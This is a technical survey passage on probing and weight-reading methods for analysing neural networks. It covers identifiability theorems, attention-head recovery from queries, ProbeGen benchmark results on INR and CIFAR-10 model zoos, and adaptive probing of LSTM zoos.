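For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues replace exact identification with a statistical guarantee. Draw N probes independently from a distribution μ over inputs, and fix a target network. With probability at least 1 − δ, every network of the same architecture that agrees with the target on all N probes also agrees with it on all inputs except a share of at most ε, measured by μ. For output probing it is enough that

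N ≥ (6/ε) · (qL · log(48eL(H + 1)/ε) + log(2/δ))

where L is the number of layers of weights and H the number of hidden neurons. The weights must again come from a bounded, closed set.

If a rival network differs from the target on more than 1% of inputs, a random probe misses the difference with probability below 0.99, and 1,000 probes all miss it with probability below 0.00005. There are infinitely many rivals, but on any N inputs they can produce only a limited number of patterns of agreement and disagreement with the target. That number grows like a power of N, with an exponent of at most qL, while the chance of missing a given rival shrinks exponentially. With enough probes, it is therefore unlikely that even one such rival goes undetected.

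For a ReLU network with layers of 2, 32, 32 and 1 neurons and ε = δ = 0.01, the formula gives about 31 million probes. This is enough, but probably far more than necessary, because the bound must hold even for worst-case networks.

For some properties, agreement on most inputs is enough. If two classifiers agree on 99% of images from a distribution, their accuracies on that distribution differ by at most one percentage point. But the guarantee limits only the share of inputs on which the networks disagree, not the size of the disagreement. If no output exceeds B in absolute value, the root-mean-square difference is at most 2B√ε, or 0.2B for ε = 0.01, but the difference at a single input can reach 2B. Two networks can satisfy the guarantee even if they differ by a tall hat covering 0.8% of the interval.

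The distribution μ matters too. If it consists of ordinary photographs, images with a particular sticker in one corner have almost no probability, so two networks can agree under μ yet respond differently to the sticker. The probability δ also applies to each target separately, so a single set of probes used for a whole zoo may fail for a few of its networks. In the 2q + 1 theorem, by contrast, the same probes work for all networks.

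### What hidden activations add

Recording the intermediate layers reduces the number of probes dramatically, because the network no longer has to be solved as a whole. Each layer multiplies known inputs by unknown weights, adds unknown biases and applies the activation σ. If the analyst also knows the layer's outputs and can undo σ, what remains for each probe pj is a linear equation:

σ⁻¹(xi(pj)) = Wi xi−1(pj) + bi

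Take a tanh network with one input, hidden neurons A and B, and a weighted sum plus a bias as its output. Three probes return these values:

| Probe x | Neuron A | Neuron B | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.462 | −0.995 | 0.371 |
| 0 | 0.462 | −0.762 | 1.986 |
| 1 | 0.905 | 0.762 | 1.349 |

Undoing tanh turns A's values into −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5. They rise by 1 for each unit of x and equal 0.5 at x = 0, so A has incoming weight 1 and bias 0.5. B's values become −3, −1 and 1, which gives weight 2 and bias −1. The output layer has three unknowns, the outgoing weights u and v and the bias c:

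−0.462u − 0.995v + c = 0.371
0.462u − 0.762v + c = 1.986
0.905u + 0.762v + c = 1.349

The solution is u = 2, v = −1 and c = 0.3, up to rounding, and the analyst now has the complete weight file.

A neuron with d incoming connections has d + 1 unknowns, including its bias, so the number of probes needed is the width of the widest layer plus one, regardless of depth. For the INR with 1,185 parameters, this means 33 probes instead of 2,371. Each probe now returns 65 numbers instead of one, so the total number of measurements falls only from 2,371 to 2,145.

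The theorem has three conditions, each corresponding to a step of the calculation. First, the activation must be injective (no two inputs give the same output) so that the analyst can undo it. Second, it must not be a polynomial. For example, if A and B passed on their weighted inputs unchanged, both would be straight lines in x, and no number of probes would give three independent equations for the output layer. The third condition excludes a set of weight settings with measure zero. For example, if A and B had the same incoming weight and the same bias, their values would always be equal, and the equations would determine only u + v.

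Training does not usually produce exact coincidences of this kind, but near-coincidences are enough to make the solution sensitive to rounding. In the example, probing at 0, 1 and 2 works as well in theory as probing at −1, 0 and 1. But both neurons are close to tanh's upper limit at x = 2, and solving with values rounded to three decimals gives u = 1.85, v = −0.96 and c = 0.40.

Sine is not injective, since sin(0.5) equals sin(π − 0.5), and sine is a common activation in INRs. Sarangi and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to the INRs in their own experiments. They record values before the sine as well, which removes the need to undo it, but the proof uses injectivity elsewhere too. For analytic activations in general, they prove a weaker bound of q plus the number of parameters in the largest layer plus one. That barely improves on output probing, as the comparison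 for layers of 2, 32, 32 and 1 neurons makes clear:

| Activation | Recorded values | Sufficient number of probes | What agreement on the probes guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic, such as sine | Outputs | 2,371 | Same function |
| Analytic, such as sine | All layers | 2,242 | Same function |
| Analytic, injective and non-polynomial, such as tanh | All layers | 33 | Same weights, for almost every target |
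| ReLU | Outputs | About 31 million | Agreement on 99% of inputs, with probability 99% |
| ReLU | All layers | About 9 million | The same, for every layer |

For tanh, one probe more than the maximal width is exactly the number needed. With a single hidden layer of m neurons, m probes give only m equations for the m + 1 unknowns of the output layer, so other outgoing weights also fit every recorded value. The researchers prove that for almost every target, some of these alternatives compute a different function.

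The calculation assumes that the analyst knows which recorded value belongs to which neuron. A predictor that ignores neuron order can keep each neuron's responses to all probes together in one vector and treat a layer as an unordered set of these vectors. In the example, A's vector would be (−0.462, 0.462, 0.905). Sarangi and colleagues prove that predictors of this form, including their own HiddenProbe, can approximate any continuous function-level property with the same small number of probes, as long as the weights stay away from the exceptional settings.

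### Attention layers

Similar arguments work for attention, the component of transformers that combines information across a sequence. An attention layer takes a list of vectors called tokens. At each position it returns a weighted average of all the tokens, each multiplied by a value matrix W. At position i, the weight of token pj is proportional to exp(piᵀ M pj), where M is a score matrix.

Sarangi and colleagues recover a single attention head with d + 1 probes, where d is the number of components in a token. The first d probes are inputs of one token. The average then has a single term with weight 1, so M drops out and the output is pW. These d probes give W. The last probe is an input with d + 1 tokens. If W is invertible, the analyst can work out the weights of the averages and take logarithms of their ratios to get M.

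With d = 1, the matrices W and M are both numbers. Suppose the input (1) returns 3, so W = 3, and the input (2, 1) returns 5.642 at its last position. This is a weighted average of 6 and 3 in which the token 2 has weight (5.642 − 3)/3 = 0.881. The scores at the last position are 2M and M, and they differ by log(0.881/0.119) ≈ 2, so M ≈ 2.

A layer usually has several heads, each with its own pair of matrices, and adds up their results. For a stack of such layers with at most h heads each, Sarangi and colleagues prove that d(2h + 1) + 1 probes identify the function of almost every target if the analyst records every layer. With 64 components and four heads, that is 577 probes, however many layers there are. The general theorem for outputs alone requires 28,673 probes for just one such layer with heads of the usual size. The stack leaves out the feedforward blocks and normalization of real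 transformers. Finding weights that match the recorded values also means solving a nonlinear problem, and the researchers have no guarantee of solving it.

Other researchers have studied what an outsider can recover from outputs alone, partly because someone could copy a commercial model through its interface. In *Provably Learning Attention with Queries*, Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) exactly recover one attention head that returns a single number at the last token, using d one-token queries followed by d² two-token queries. If the score matrix has a low rank r, a number of queries proportional to rd is enough. They also show that small errors in the outputs lead to small errors in the recovered parameters, under conditions that keep the attention weights away from 0 and 1.

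With several heads, the parameters are no longer unique. If two heads have the same score matrix, only the sum of their value vectors affects the output. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries*, merge such heads and discard those that cancel out. They prove that the outputs on inputs of three tokens determine everything that remains. Their recovery algorithm uses longer inputs, in which one altered token stands next to m copies of another. Compared with a single copy on its own, the output then changes by

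R(m) = c1r1/(m + r1) + … + cHrH/(m + rH)

with one term per head. As m grows, the heads fade at different rates, and 2H values of R are enough to separate them. In total, the algorithm needs 4Hd² − 2H + 1 queries. For four heads and 64 components, that is 65,529 queries to recover 16,640 numbers. The algorithm assumes exact outputs, and Kim and Kim show that when two heads are nearly alike, it can magnify small errors without limit.

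### Fixed and adaptive probes

Kim and Kim choose all their queries in advance. Herrmann and colleagues ask how much an analyst gains by choosing each query based on earlier answers. In their model, an "interrogator" has a list D of distinct functions and must find out which one is inside a black box.

At most |D| − 1 queries are needed, even if the interrogator fixes them beforehand. Any two different functions disagree on some input, and that input splits the list into two smaller groups. Each group with more than one member can be split again in the same way. It takes |D| − 1 splits to reach |D| groups of one, and the interrogator can submit all the inputs that make those splits.

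In the worst case, adaptive queries save nothing. Suppose the unknown function is one of ξ1, …, ξL, where ξi returns 0 on the input i and returns every other input unchanged. If the function is ξi, each query other than i rules out only one candidate, so identifying the function can take L − 1 queries, whatever their order.

Adaptive queries help when each answer shows where to ask next. Suppose every function hides a string of k bits. The input is a shorter string. If it matches the beginning of the hidden string, the function returns the next bit, and otherwise it returns "no". Let k = 3 and let the hidden string be 101:

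1. The empty string returns 1.
2. The string 1 returns 0.
3. The string 10 returns 1, which completes the hidden string.

In general, k adaptive queries are enough. An interrogator who must fix the queries in advance needs many more. For k = 3, the functions for 100 and 101 differ only on the query 10, so the list must include it. The list must also include 00, 01 and 11 to separate the other pairs that share their first two bits. For any k, it must include all 2^(k−1) strings of length k − 1. For k = 20, that is 524,288 fixed queries, compared with 20 adaptive ones.

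Herrmann and colleagues prove the exponential gap with a family of functions closer to what recurrent networks learn. Each function describes a formal language whose strings consist of k different tokens in a fixed order, and the languages differ in how often each token appears relative to the first. Given the beginning of a string, the function returns the tokens that may come next. An adaptive interrogator uses the function to generate a whole string, one token at a time, and then counts the tokens. If each of the k − 1 relative counts can take M values, this takes roughly M(k − 1) queries, while fixed queries need on the order of M^(k−1). With four tokens and six values, the adaptive method needs about 20 queries and the fixed method at least 180. The researchers later tested this advantage on trained networks.

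### Identification without learning

In this model, the interrogator already has the list of functions and enough computing power to search it. A predictor trained on a model zoo must learn from labelled examples which probes to use and how to interpret the responses, and none of these theorems bounds the number of examples it needs.

A probe can identify every network in a finite zoo without helping to predict the labels of new networks. Tanh networks compute analytic functions, and two different analytic functions agree only on a set of inputs with measure zero. In a zoo of 15,000 tanh networks that all compute different functions, a single random probe with exact outputs therefore gives 15,000 different responses with probability one. A lookup table from responses to labels would be perfect on this zoo, but it would be useless for a new network, whose response is not in the table, unless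 networks with similar responses also tend to have similar labels.

More probes can make learning harder. With 2,371 probes and 2,000 training networks, the classifier would have more features than training examples. A few well-chosen probes may then predict better, although they reveal far less about which network produced the outputs.

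## Controlled comparisons on small image networks

The theorems do not establish which approach predicts better from a limited model zoo. In a 2025 paper at the ICLR machine-learning conference, Kahana and colleagues tested this on four collections of small image networks. Researchers who build metanetworks had mostly used learned probes as an add-on, but Kahana and colleagues used probes alone. They found that learned probes were no better than random ones, and designed a better way to learn them.

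### Four benchmarks

Two of the collections contain INRs trained by Navon and colleagues, one for the MNIST digits and one for Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothing in ten classes. The predictor classifies the image stored in each INR, and its score is the share of INRs it gets right.

The other two collections consist of classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, and the predictor estimates their test accuracy. CIFAR10-GS is the greyscale part of the Small CNN Zoo, where all networks have the same architecture. *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks* introduced CIFAR10 Wild Park as well as Neural Graphs, a graph metanetwork and the main weight-reading method in this comparison. Kofinas and colleagues trained 2,800 convolutional networks for 200 to 1,000 epochs (passes through the training images) and saved 117,241 checkpoints, about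 42 per network. The networks have two to five layers, filters of three sizes and six kinds of activation function, and some have skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next layer. All checkpoints from one training run go into either the predictor's training set or its test set, so near-duplicates are not split between the two.

The score on the two accuracy tasks is Kendall's tau, which compares networks in pairs. Suppose three networks have true accuracies of 40%, 55% and 70%, and a predictor estimates 50%, 45% and 72%. The predictor orders two of the three pairs correctly and one incorrectly, so tau is (2 − 1)/3 ≈ 0.33. Estimates of 10%, 20% and 30% would score a perfect 1, because only the order counts. If there are no ties, a tau of t means the predictor orders a fraction (1 + t)/2 of pairs correctly, so a tau of 0.9 corresponds to 95% of pairs.

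### Plain probing against Neural Graphs

Kahana and colleagues compared plain probing with two weight-reading methods. The first passes layer statistics to boosted decision trees. The second is the transformer version of Neural Graphs, which they tested with and without probes as extra input. The scores are averages over five training runs.

| Method | Number of probes | MNIST INRs (accuracy) | Fashion-MNIST INRs (accuracy) | CIFAR10-GS (tau) | Wild Park (tau) |
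|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0 | 0.398 | 0.418 | 0.914 | 0.719 |
| Neural Graphs | 0 | 0.923 | 0.727 | 0.935 | 0.817 |
| Neural Graphs | 64 | 0.967 | 0.736 | 0.938 | 0.888 |
| Neural Graphs | 128 | 0.976 | 0.745 | 0.938 | 0.885 |
| Plain probing | 64 | 0.873 | 0.784 | 0.933 | 0.885 |
| Plain probing | 128 | 0.955 | 0.808 | 0.936 | 0.889 |

The researchers conclude that plain probing, given enough probes, outperforms Neural Graphs without probes, but the support for this varies by task. On Fashion-MNIST, plain probing leads by almost 6 points with 64 probes and by 8 with 128. On Wild Park, it leads by about 0.07 with either number, which means that it orders about 94% of pairs correctly and Neural Graphs about 91%. On MNIST, it trails by 5 points with 64 probes and leads by 3 with 128. On CIFAR10-GS, the two methods are level.

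The wide margin on Wild Park probably has to do with its mix of architectures. A probing predictor runs each network, so the activation functions and skip connections take effect automatically, whereas a metanetwork has to learn what they do. When Kofinas and colleagues removed information about each neuron's activation function from their transformer's input, the transformer's tau fell from 0.817 to 0.728, about the level of layer statistics. Sarangi and colleagues also attribute probing's strong results on Wild Park to the varied architectures.

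Tuning may explain part of the margin too. The 0.817 score matches the one Kofinas and colleagues had published for a very small transformer, with 8 features per connection and 16 per neuron, trained for only ten epochs. Sarangi and colleagues list a newer weight-reading method, the DNG-Encoder, at 0.874, much closer to plain probing.

Neural Graphs with probes uses the weights, the hidden activations and the outputs. Kofinas and colleagues had added probes only for INRs, and Kahana and colleagues extended this to the classifiers. On Wild Park, adding 64 probes raised tau from 0.817 to 0.888, the same level as plain probing, so the weights made no measurable difference once the predictor had the responses to the probes.

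On Fashion-MNIST, the combination did worse than probing alone. With 128 probes each, Neural Graphs scored 0.745 and plain probing 0.808. A predictor with more information could in principle ignore what it doesn't need, so the lower score must come from how it learns. Kofinas and colleagues suspect that Neural Graphs overfits on INRs, learning peculiarities of the training examples that don't carry over to new ones. They cite Navon and colleagues, who gained 8 points of accuracy by training nine additional INRs for each training image. Ten INRs of the same image have different weights, so a metanetwork has to learn from examples that they belong together, whereas a probing predictor gets nearly the same responses from all ten.

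### A metanetwork that also respects scaling

Kahana and colleagues did not include a stronger metanetwork that had appeared a few months earlier. *Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) extended graph metanetworks to scaling symmetry, covering both the rescaling of ReLU neurons and sign flips. The INRs in the benchmarks use sine activations, which allow only sign flips. An INR with 64 hidden neurons can have 2⁶⁴ (about 1.8 × 10¹⁹) sign patterns for each ordering of its neurons.

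Their method, ScaleGMN, deals with this redundancy at two points. When it passes information from a neuron along a connection, it multiplies the neuron's features by those of the connection, so the product stays the same if the neuron's features double and its outgoing weight halves. Before the final prediction, ScaleGMN also removes the scale from each neuron's features. For ReLU networks, it divides the features by their length, so that (2, −1) and (4, −2) both become (0.89, −0.45). For sine and tanh, it applies a small network to the features x and to −x and adds the results, so the sum is the same for either sign.

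ScaleGMN, which reads weights, reached 0.966 on MNIST, 0.808 on Fashion-MNIST and 0.941 on CIFAR10-GS. Plain probing with 128 probes reached 0.955, 0.808 and 0.936. ScaleGMN is ahead on MNIST and level on Fashion-MNIST, and its lead on CIFAR10-GS is smaller than the variation between its own runs (±0.006). Small differences mean little because the scores come from separate papers, but these scores don't support a general claim that plain probing beats weight-reading. ScaleGMN has no score on Wild Park because it cannot handle skip connections.

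Kalogeropoulos and colleagues also tried to teach other metanetworks the symmetry by training them on copies of the INRs with randomly flipped signs. This raised the metanetworks' scores on Fashion-MNIST by 1 to 4 points, to 72% at most. For ReLU classifiers, training on randomly rescaled copies made the predictions worse. A ReLU neuron can be rescaled by any positive number, and the researchers note that no choice of random factors is sure to cover the whole range.

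### Learned and random probes

Kahana and colleagues tested how much learning the probes helped by replacing the learned probes with fixed inputs and training only the classifier. For INRs, they drew random points from the square that contains the image. For the CIFAR-10 classifiers, they used "dead leaves" images, computer-generated pictures of randomly placed, overlapping shapes. These have edges and uniform areas, as photographs do, but no recognizable objects.

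Kahana and colleagues found that synthetic probes were as effective as learned ones. But on Fashion-MNIST, random points were clearly better than learned probes, scoring 0.832 against 0.784 with 64 probes and 0.856 against 0.808 with 128. A classifier given an INR's values at 128 random points also outperforms ScaleGMN, which takes all the weights as input, by almost 5 points.

The researchers attribute the problem to overfitting. The learned image probes look like fine-grained noise, similar to the adversarial patterns that make classifiers fail. A colour image in CIFAR-10 format has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers, so 128 probes add 393,216 adjustable numbers to the predictor. Training can fit these to accidental differences between the networks in the zoo.

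This explanation fits INRs less well, since each probe is a pair of coordinates and 128 probes add only 256 numbers. For INRs, the position of the probes seems to matter more. Kahana and colleagues plotted the learned points for MNIST and found them scattered widely, some far outside the image, while the random points all lay inside it. An INR is trained only on the area of the image, so its values elsewhere carry little information about what the image shows.

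### A shared generator for the probes

The researchers' remedy, ProbeGen, changes how training produces the probes. Each probe pi gets a code zi of 32 learned numbers, and a generator G, which all probes share, turns the code into an input:

pi = G(zi)

Training adjusts the codes, the generator and the classifier together. For images, the generator is five or six convolutional layers that each double the picture's height and width. The first layers determine the coarse layout, and the later ones fill in the detail. For INRs, two fully connected layers turn the code into a pair of coordinates.

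Networks that generate images normally apply a nonlinear activation after each layer, which lets them produce a much wider range of pictures. ProbeGen leaves out these activations, so all its layers are linear. Stacking linear layers adds no expressive power. Applying three matrices in turn is the same as applying their product,

W3(W2(W1z)) = (W3W2W1)z

so a single layer with the matrix W3W2W1 would produce the same probes. But gradient descent adjusts the three matrices separately, and this changes which products it tends to find.

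The effect appears even with single numbers, such as two weights of 1 and 0.01. If the gradient of the error is −1 for both, ordinary gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 adds 0.1 to each, which gives 1.1 and 0.11. The result changes if each weight is written as a product of two factors, 1 × 1 and 0.1 × 0.1, and gradient descent adjusts the factors, because the gradient for each factor is proportional to the other factor. The factors of the first weight grow by 0.1 to 1.1, so the weight gains 0.21 and becomes 1.21. The factors of the second weight grow by only 0.01 to 0.11, so that weight gains 0.0021 and becomes 0.0121.

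In a stack of matrices, the same mechanism favours patterns that are already strong and holds back weak ones. The generator therefore tends to build its probes from a few dominant patterns, even though it could represent many. Kahana and colleagues base their design on a study of this implicit regularization in deep linear networks by Arora and colleagues (2019).

For images, the short codes impose a stricter limit. Because the generator is linear, every probe is a weighted sum of the same 32 patterns, plus at most one shared fixed image, whereas plain probing can choose 128 unrelated images. INRs have no such limit, because a linear map from 32 numbers to two coordinates can reach every point. ProbeGen can therefore use the same points as plain probing, so any improvement on INRs must come from how training proceeds.

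With 128 probes, ProbeGen scored 0.984 on MNIST, 0.877 on Fashion-MNIST, 0.957 on CIFAR10-GS and 0.932 on Wild Park. It beat Neural Graphs with the same number of probes on all four tasks, although it uses only the outputs. It also beat ScaleGMN on the three tasks where both were tested, by almost 7 points on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR10-GS, where the other methods had scored nearly the same, it put about a third fewer pairs in the wrong order than plain probing did.

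Random points are a better baseline than plain probing for judging the value of learning the probes. On Fashion-MNIST, ProbeGen scores 7 points higher than plain probing but only 2 higher than random points, so most of its gain over plain probing comes from avoiding the harm of badly placed probes. In Kahana and colleagues' MNIST plots, which fit this explanation, ProbeGen puts its points mostly on and around the digit. A person can recognize the digit from these points even though they cover less than 20% of the pixels.

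### Tests of the design

Kahana and colleagues varied the generator to see which of its features matter. Adding nonlinear activations between the layers lowered test scores and widened the gap between training and test scores. Plain probing, which has no generator, had the widest gap. Both results support the overfitting diagnosis, since probes worked worse on new networks when the predictor could shape them more freely.

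They also replaced the convolutional layers with fully connected ones. Convolutional layers encourage local structure such as patches and edges, while fully connected layers treat all pixels as unrelated. The convolutional generator did better at every depth they tried. This comparison slightly favours the fully connected version, because a direct copy with the same dimensions overfitted so badly that they had to use smaller layers.

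The number of probes mattered on one task and hardly at all on the other:

| Number of probes | Fashion-MNIST, plain (accuracy) | Fashion-MNIST, ProbeGen (accuracy) | Wild Park, plain (tau) | Wild Park, ProbeGen (tau) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.686 | 0.805 | 0.882 | 0.926 |
| 32 | 0.764 | 0.844 | 0.884 | 0.930 |
| 64 | 0.784 | 0.861 | 0.885 | 0.933 |
| 128 | 0.808 | 0.877 | 0.889 | 0.932 |

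On Fashion-MNIST, 16 ProbeGen probes do about as well as 128 plain ones, and both methods keep improving with more probes. On Wild Park, 16 probes give almost the full score. This difference makes sense if Fashion-MNIST requires a picture of the garment, which gets sharper with each added point, while Wild Park requires something that a few responses reveal.

### Computing cost

Kahana and colleagues counted the arithmetic operations that ProbeGen and Neural Graphs with probes each used for a batch of 64 networks and 128 probes. On the MNIST INRs, ProbeGen needed 0.02 billion operations and Neural Graphs needed 63.40 billion. On CIFAR10-GS, ProbeGen needed 3.41 billion and Neural Graphs needed 94.56 billion. Kahana and colleagues say ProbeGen uses 30 to 1,000 times fewer operations, but the rounded counts give ratios of about 28 for CIFAR10-GS and 3,000 for MNIST.

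Neural Graphs also runs the probes in this comparison, but they account for little of its computation. ProbeGen runs just as many, so almost all the extra computation comes from processing the weights as a graph. The transformer version compares every neuron with every other, so a network with ten times as many neurons has a hundred times as many pairs.

The advantage of probing is smaller for the convolutional classifiers because they use each filter weight many times per image, so running them takes a lot of compute for their size. The compute needed for probing grows with the compute needed to run the network, while the compute needed for weight-reading grows with the number of neurons and weights.

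ProbeGen needs gradients through every network in the batch, which the researchers list as one of its limitations. They compare the resources this takes to those for training such a network, and they expect difficulties with large models such as the image generator Stable Diffusion. Random probes don't need these gradients. One can run each network in the zoo once, store the responses and train only the classifier. On Fashion-MNIST, accuracy would be 2 points lower than with ProbeGen.

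### What the benchmarks reward

With enough probes, classifying an INR becomes ordinary image classification, while a predictor that reads the weights has to reach the same answer indirectly. Kofinas and colleagues acknowledge that metanetworks still do worse on INRs than ordinary networks do on the original images. The success of 128 random points on Fashion-MNIST is therefore unsurprising, since they amount to about a sixth of each image's 784 pixels.

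The INR results therefore show that it is easier to recognize an image by looking at parts of it than by studying the weights that encode it. They provide much less evidence about properties that a network's outputs don't display so directly. The class of the stored image is a fact about the INR's training data, but an INR is an unusual case because its outputs reproduce that data. A classifier outputs class probabilities, so finding out which photographs it was trained on is harder.

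However, these benchmarks come from research on reading weights, not from probing researchers. Navon and colleagues built the INR collections to test a metanetwork, and Kalogeropoulos and colleagues call INRs "the most appropriate testbed" for graph metanetworks. INRs are appealing partly because they can also store 3D shapes and physical quantities, so a single method for reading weights might replace the separate architectures now used for each kind of data. But researchers can probe an INR of a 3D shape at chosen points just as easily as an INR of an image.

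The accuracy tasks also have a shortcut. Kahana and colleagues noticed that the class probabilities in response to ProbeGen's probes were more evenly spread for inaccurate networks and more sharply peaked for accurate ones. Entropy measures this spread:

H = −(q1 log q1 + … + q10 log q10)

Here q1, …, q10 are the probabilities of the ten classes. If a network gives each class a probability of 10%, H is 2.30. If it gives one class 91% and each of the others 1%, H is 0.50. The researchers trained a classifier that received only the entropy for each probe, not which classes the network favoured. It reached a tau of 0.877 on Wild Park, well above the 0.817 of Neural Graphs without probes and close to the 0.889 of plain probing.

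Confidence is a good guide to accuracy in this zoo, perhaps partly because the zoo contains many checkpoints from each training run. Early in training, a network's confidence and accuracy are both low, and they usually rise together. But a network trained on wrongly labelled photographs may be as confident as an accurate one. Learning from normally trained networks does little to teach a predictor to distinguish the two, and a high tau on Wild Park doesn't show that it can.

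ProbeGen's tau of 0.932 shows that it uses more than entropy. Weight-reading methods can also rely on shortcuts. On CIFAR10-GS, layer statistics reach 0.914 without any information about how the neurons connect, so a method can score high without analyzing the weights in detail. That high baseline leaves little room to separate better methods from worse ones.

Probing requires inputs and outputs to mean the same thing in every network, which Kahana and colleagues list as another limitation. All four benchmarks meet this requirement too. Each INR maps coordinates to brightness, and each classifier assigns images to the same ten CIFAR-10 classes, with its outputs in the same order.

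### Replies from weight-reading researchers

Kalogeropoulos and colleagues, writing before ProbeGen, describe probes as an additional engineering strategy that could be combined with their metanetwork. The results for Neural Graphs suggest that adding probes might help on some tasks and not on others, since probes raised its tau on Wild Park by 0.07, but it still did worse than plain probing on Fashion-MNIST. *What Linear Probes Miss* (2026), a study of layer probing, offers some support for combining information from weights and outputs. It reports that, on the MNIST INRs, a predictor given the outputs for 128 learned inputs and products of the weight matrices and learned vectors did better than several equivariant metanetworks. That comparison shows the value of the combination over reading weights alone, but it doesn't show how much the weight products add to the outputs.

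In *Weight-Space Mixture-of-Experts for Implicit Neural Representation Classification*, Janik and Byra (2026) argue more directly that probing ignores useful structure in the weights. Their transformer takes an INR's weights as input and routes neurons from different layers through different specialized subnetworks. It reaches 99.06% accuracy on MNIST and 90.72% on Fashion-MNIST, compared with 98.40% and 87.70% for ProbeGen.

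The two methods classified different INRs, though. Navon and colleagues trained each INR separately. Janik and Byra learned one starting network for the whole dataset, then took six gradient steps from it to produce each image's INR. Their transformer receives only the changes from the starting weights. During training, its classification errors also adjust the starting network, so the INRs come to store images in a form that the transformer can classify easily. Janik and Byra's INRs are also larger, with four hidden layers instead of two.

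Starting every INR from the same weights removes most of the neuron-ordering problem, because neurons in the same position probably still play similar roles after six steps. Janik and Byra's transformer uses this by giving each neuron a learned marker for its position, which would be useless if the order were arbitrary. In a variant where the classification errors do not influence the INRs, accuracy drops to 97.87% on MNIST and 87.57% on Fashion-MNIST, slightly below ProbeGen on both.

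Janik and Byra's results are good evidence that weight-reading can work very well for people who control how the networks are made, such as those who store their own images as INRs. The results don't help an analyst who receives a network that someone else trained from an unknown starting point. A direct comparison with ProbeGen would also require running it on the same INRs.

Another possible argument for weight-reading is that it makes different mistakes. *On the Internal Representations of Graph Metanetworks* (2025) compares ScaleGMN on INRs with ordinary classifiers on the original images. It includes an example that the image classifiers get wrong and ScaleGMN gets right, regardless of the random initialization. If such cases were common, combining the two predictors could work better than using either alone, but one example doesn't show that they are common.

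Researchers still use these benchmarks both for reading weights and for probing. The experiments in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (October 2026) again consist of INR classification and accuracy prediction, now with networks of different widths. Sarangi and colleagues slightly improved on ProbeGen's scores on all four tasks by also recording hidden activations.

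## Questioning recurrent networks with fixed and adaptive probes

The networks in the image benchmarks all take a single input and return a single output. A recurrent network instead reads a sequence one element at a time and keeps an internal state, a list of numbers that it updates at every step. Its output therefore depends on everything it has read so far.

This gives an analyst a reason to choose probes adaptively, since the response to one element can suggest which element to try next. Herrmann and colleagues tested the idea in a 2024 ICML paper. They used one protocol to compare six encoders, which are models that summarize a network in a short list of numbers. Four read the network's weights, and two probed it with inputs.

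### Two collections of LSTMs

The researchers built two model zoos of 1,000 LSTMs each. An LSTM is a recurrent network in which learned gates control what the state keeps and discards. Each network has two layers of 32 hidden units, with about 14,000 weights in one zoo and 15,000 in the other. The researchers saved each network at nine points between training steps 0 and 20,000, together with 100 sequences of its inputs and outputs. The paper's appendix gives a single learning rate schedule for all the networks, although Han and colleagues write in their survey that the learning rate differs between them.

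In the first zoo, each LSTM learned to generate strings from one formal language of the form

aⁿ bⁿ⁺ⁱ cⁿ⁺ʲ dⁿ⁺ᵏ

where i, j and k are fixed for the language and n varies from string to string. With i = 1, j = −1 and k = 2, the strings include abbddd and aabbbcdddd. Each of the three numbers runs from −3 to 2, which makes 216 languages. A network's accuracy is the share of its generated strings that belong to its language.

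In the second zoo, each LSTM learned to recognize MNIST digits given as a sequence of 49 square tiles. All the digits for one network were rotated by the same angle, chosen at random for that network. Each network predicted the digit after every tile, but only the last prediction counted towards its accuracy.

The training, validation and test networks share no languages or angles. The test networks also differ slightly from the others because they come from the languages where the absolute values of i, j and k have the smallest sum, and from angles between 312 and 360 degrees. All training and validation angles are below 312 degrees.

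Herrmann and colleagues describe these as the first model zoos of recurrent networks. MLC@Home, a volunteer computing project, also offers up to 50,000 small recurrent networks, but they imitate only five simple machines.

### How the adaptive prober works

All six encoders reduce an LSTM to 16 numbers. The four that read weights use, respectively, layer statistics, flattened weights, a DWSNet adapted to recurrent connections, and a "parameter transformer" that treats each neuron's weights as one item in a sequence. The researchers trained the flattened and transformer versions on randomly reordered copies, since neither has permutation symmetry built in. Most encoders have about 1.25 million parameters, but the one for flattened weights has up to 2 million.

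The adaptive prober has an LSTM of its own, which keeps track of the responses. Each round goes as follows.

1. A small input network turns the prober's current state into eight inputs, one for each of eight parallel probe sequences.
2. The LSTM under study processes the eight inputs and returns eight outputs. It carries its state over from the previous round, separately for each sequence.
3. A small output network condenses the eight outputs into one vector.
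4. The prober's LSTM updates its state with this vector, and the new state goes into step 1 of the next round.

After 22 rounds for the languages or 51 for the digits, the prober's LSTM produces the 16 numbers. The fixed prober has the same parts, but in step 1 its input network receives a learned vector for each round instead of the prober's state. Every LSTM it analyzes therefore gets the same probes.

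The languages suit adaptive probing very well. Suppose a fixed probe begins with aaabbb. If i = 0, the network predicts a c next. If i = −1, the third b was already an error, and every later output is a response to a string unlike any in the network's training data. An adaptive prober can avoid this by always feeding in the letter that the network predicts next. This strategy is the source of the exponential advantage that Herrmann and colleagues proved. An error does less harm with trained LSTMs than with the functions in the proof, though, because LSTMs return probabilities even for impossible strings, and those probabilities may still carry information about the language.

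Adaptive probing also adds little time for a recurrent network, which has to process its input one element at a time anyway. With an image classifier, an adaptive prober would have to replace one batch of 128 probes with a series of separate runs.

### Training by imitation

Herrmann and colleagues first trained the encoders without labels. They paired each encoder E with an emulator A, another LSTM, which receives the 16 numbers at the start of a sequence and then tries to reproduce the original network's outputs. Training adjusts both to minimize

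Σ L(A(xₜ, E(θ)), yₜ)

where θ stands for the weights of the original network, and xₜ and yₜ are its recorded inputs and outputs. One emulator serves the whole zoo, so whatever distinguishes one LSTM from another has to pass through the 16 numbers.

The loss L compares two lists of probabilities, q from the emulator and p from the original network:

L = Σ q log(q/p)

The loss is zero if the two lists of probabilities are equal. If the original gives two letters 50% each and the emulator gives them 59% and 41%, the loss is about 0.016. If the emulator gives them 65% and 35%, the loss is about 0.046.

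The validation losses below are means over 15 training runs.

| Encoder | Formal languages | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Layer statistics | 0.051 | 0.039 |
| Flattened weights | 0.045 | 0.024 |
| Parameter transformer | 0.043 | 0.067 |
| DWSNet | 0.046 | 0.024 |
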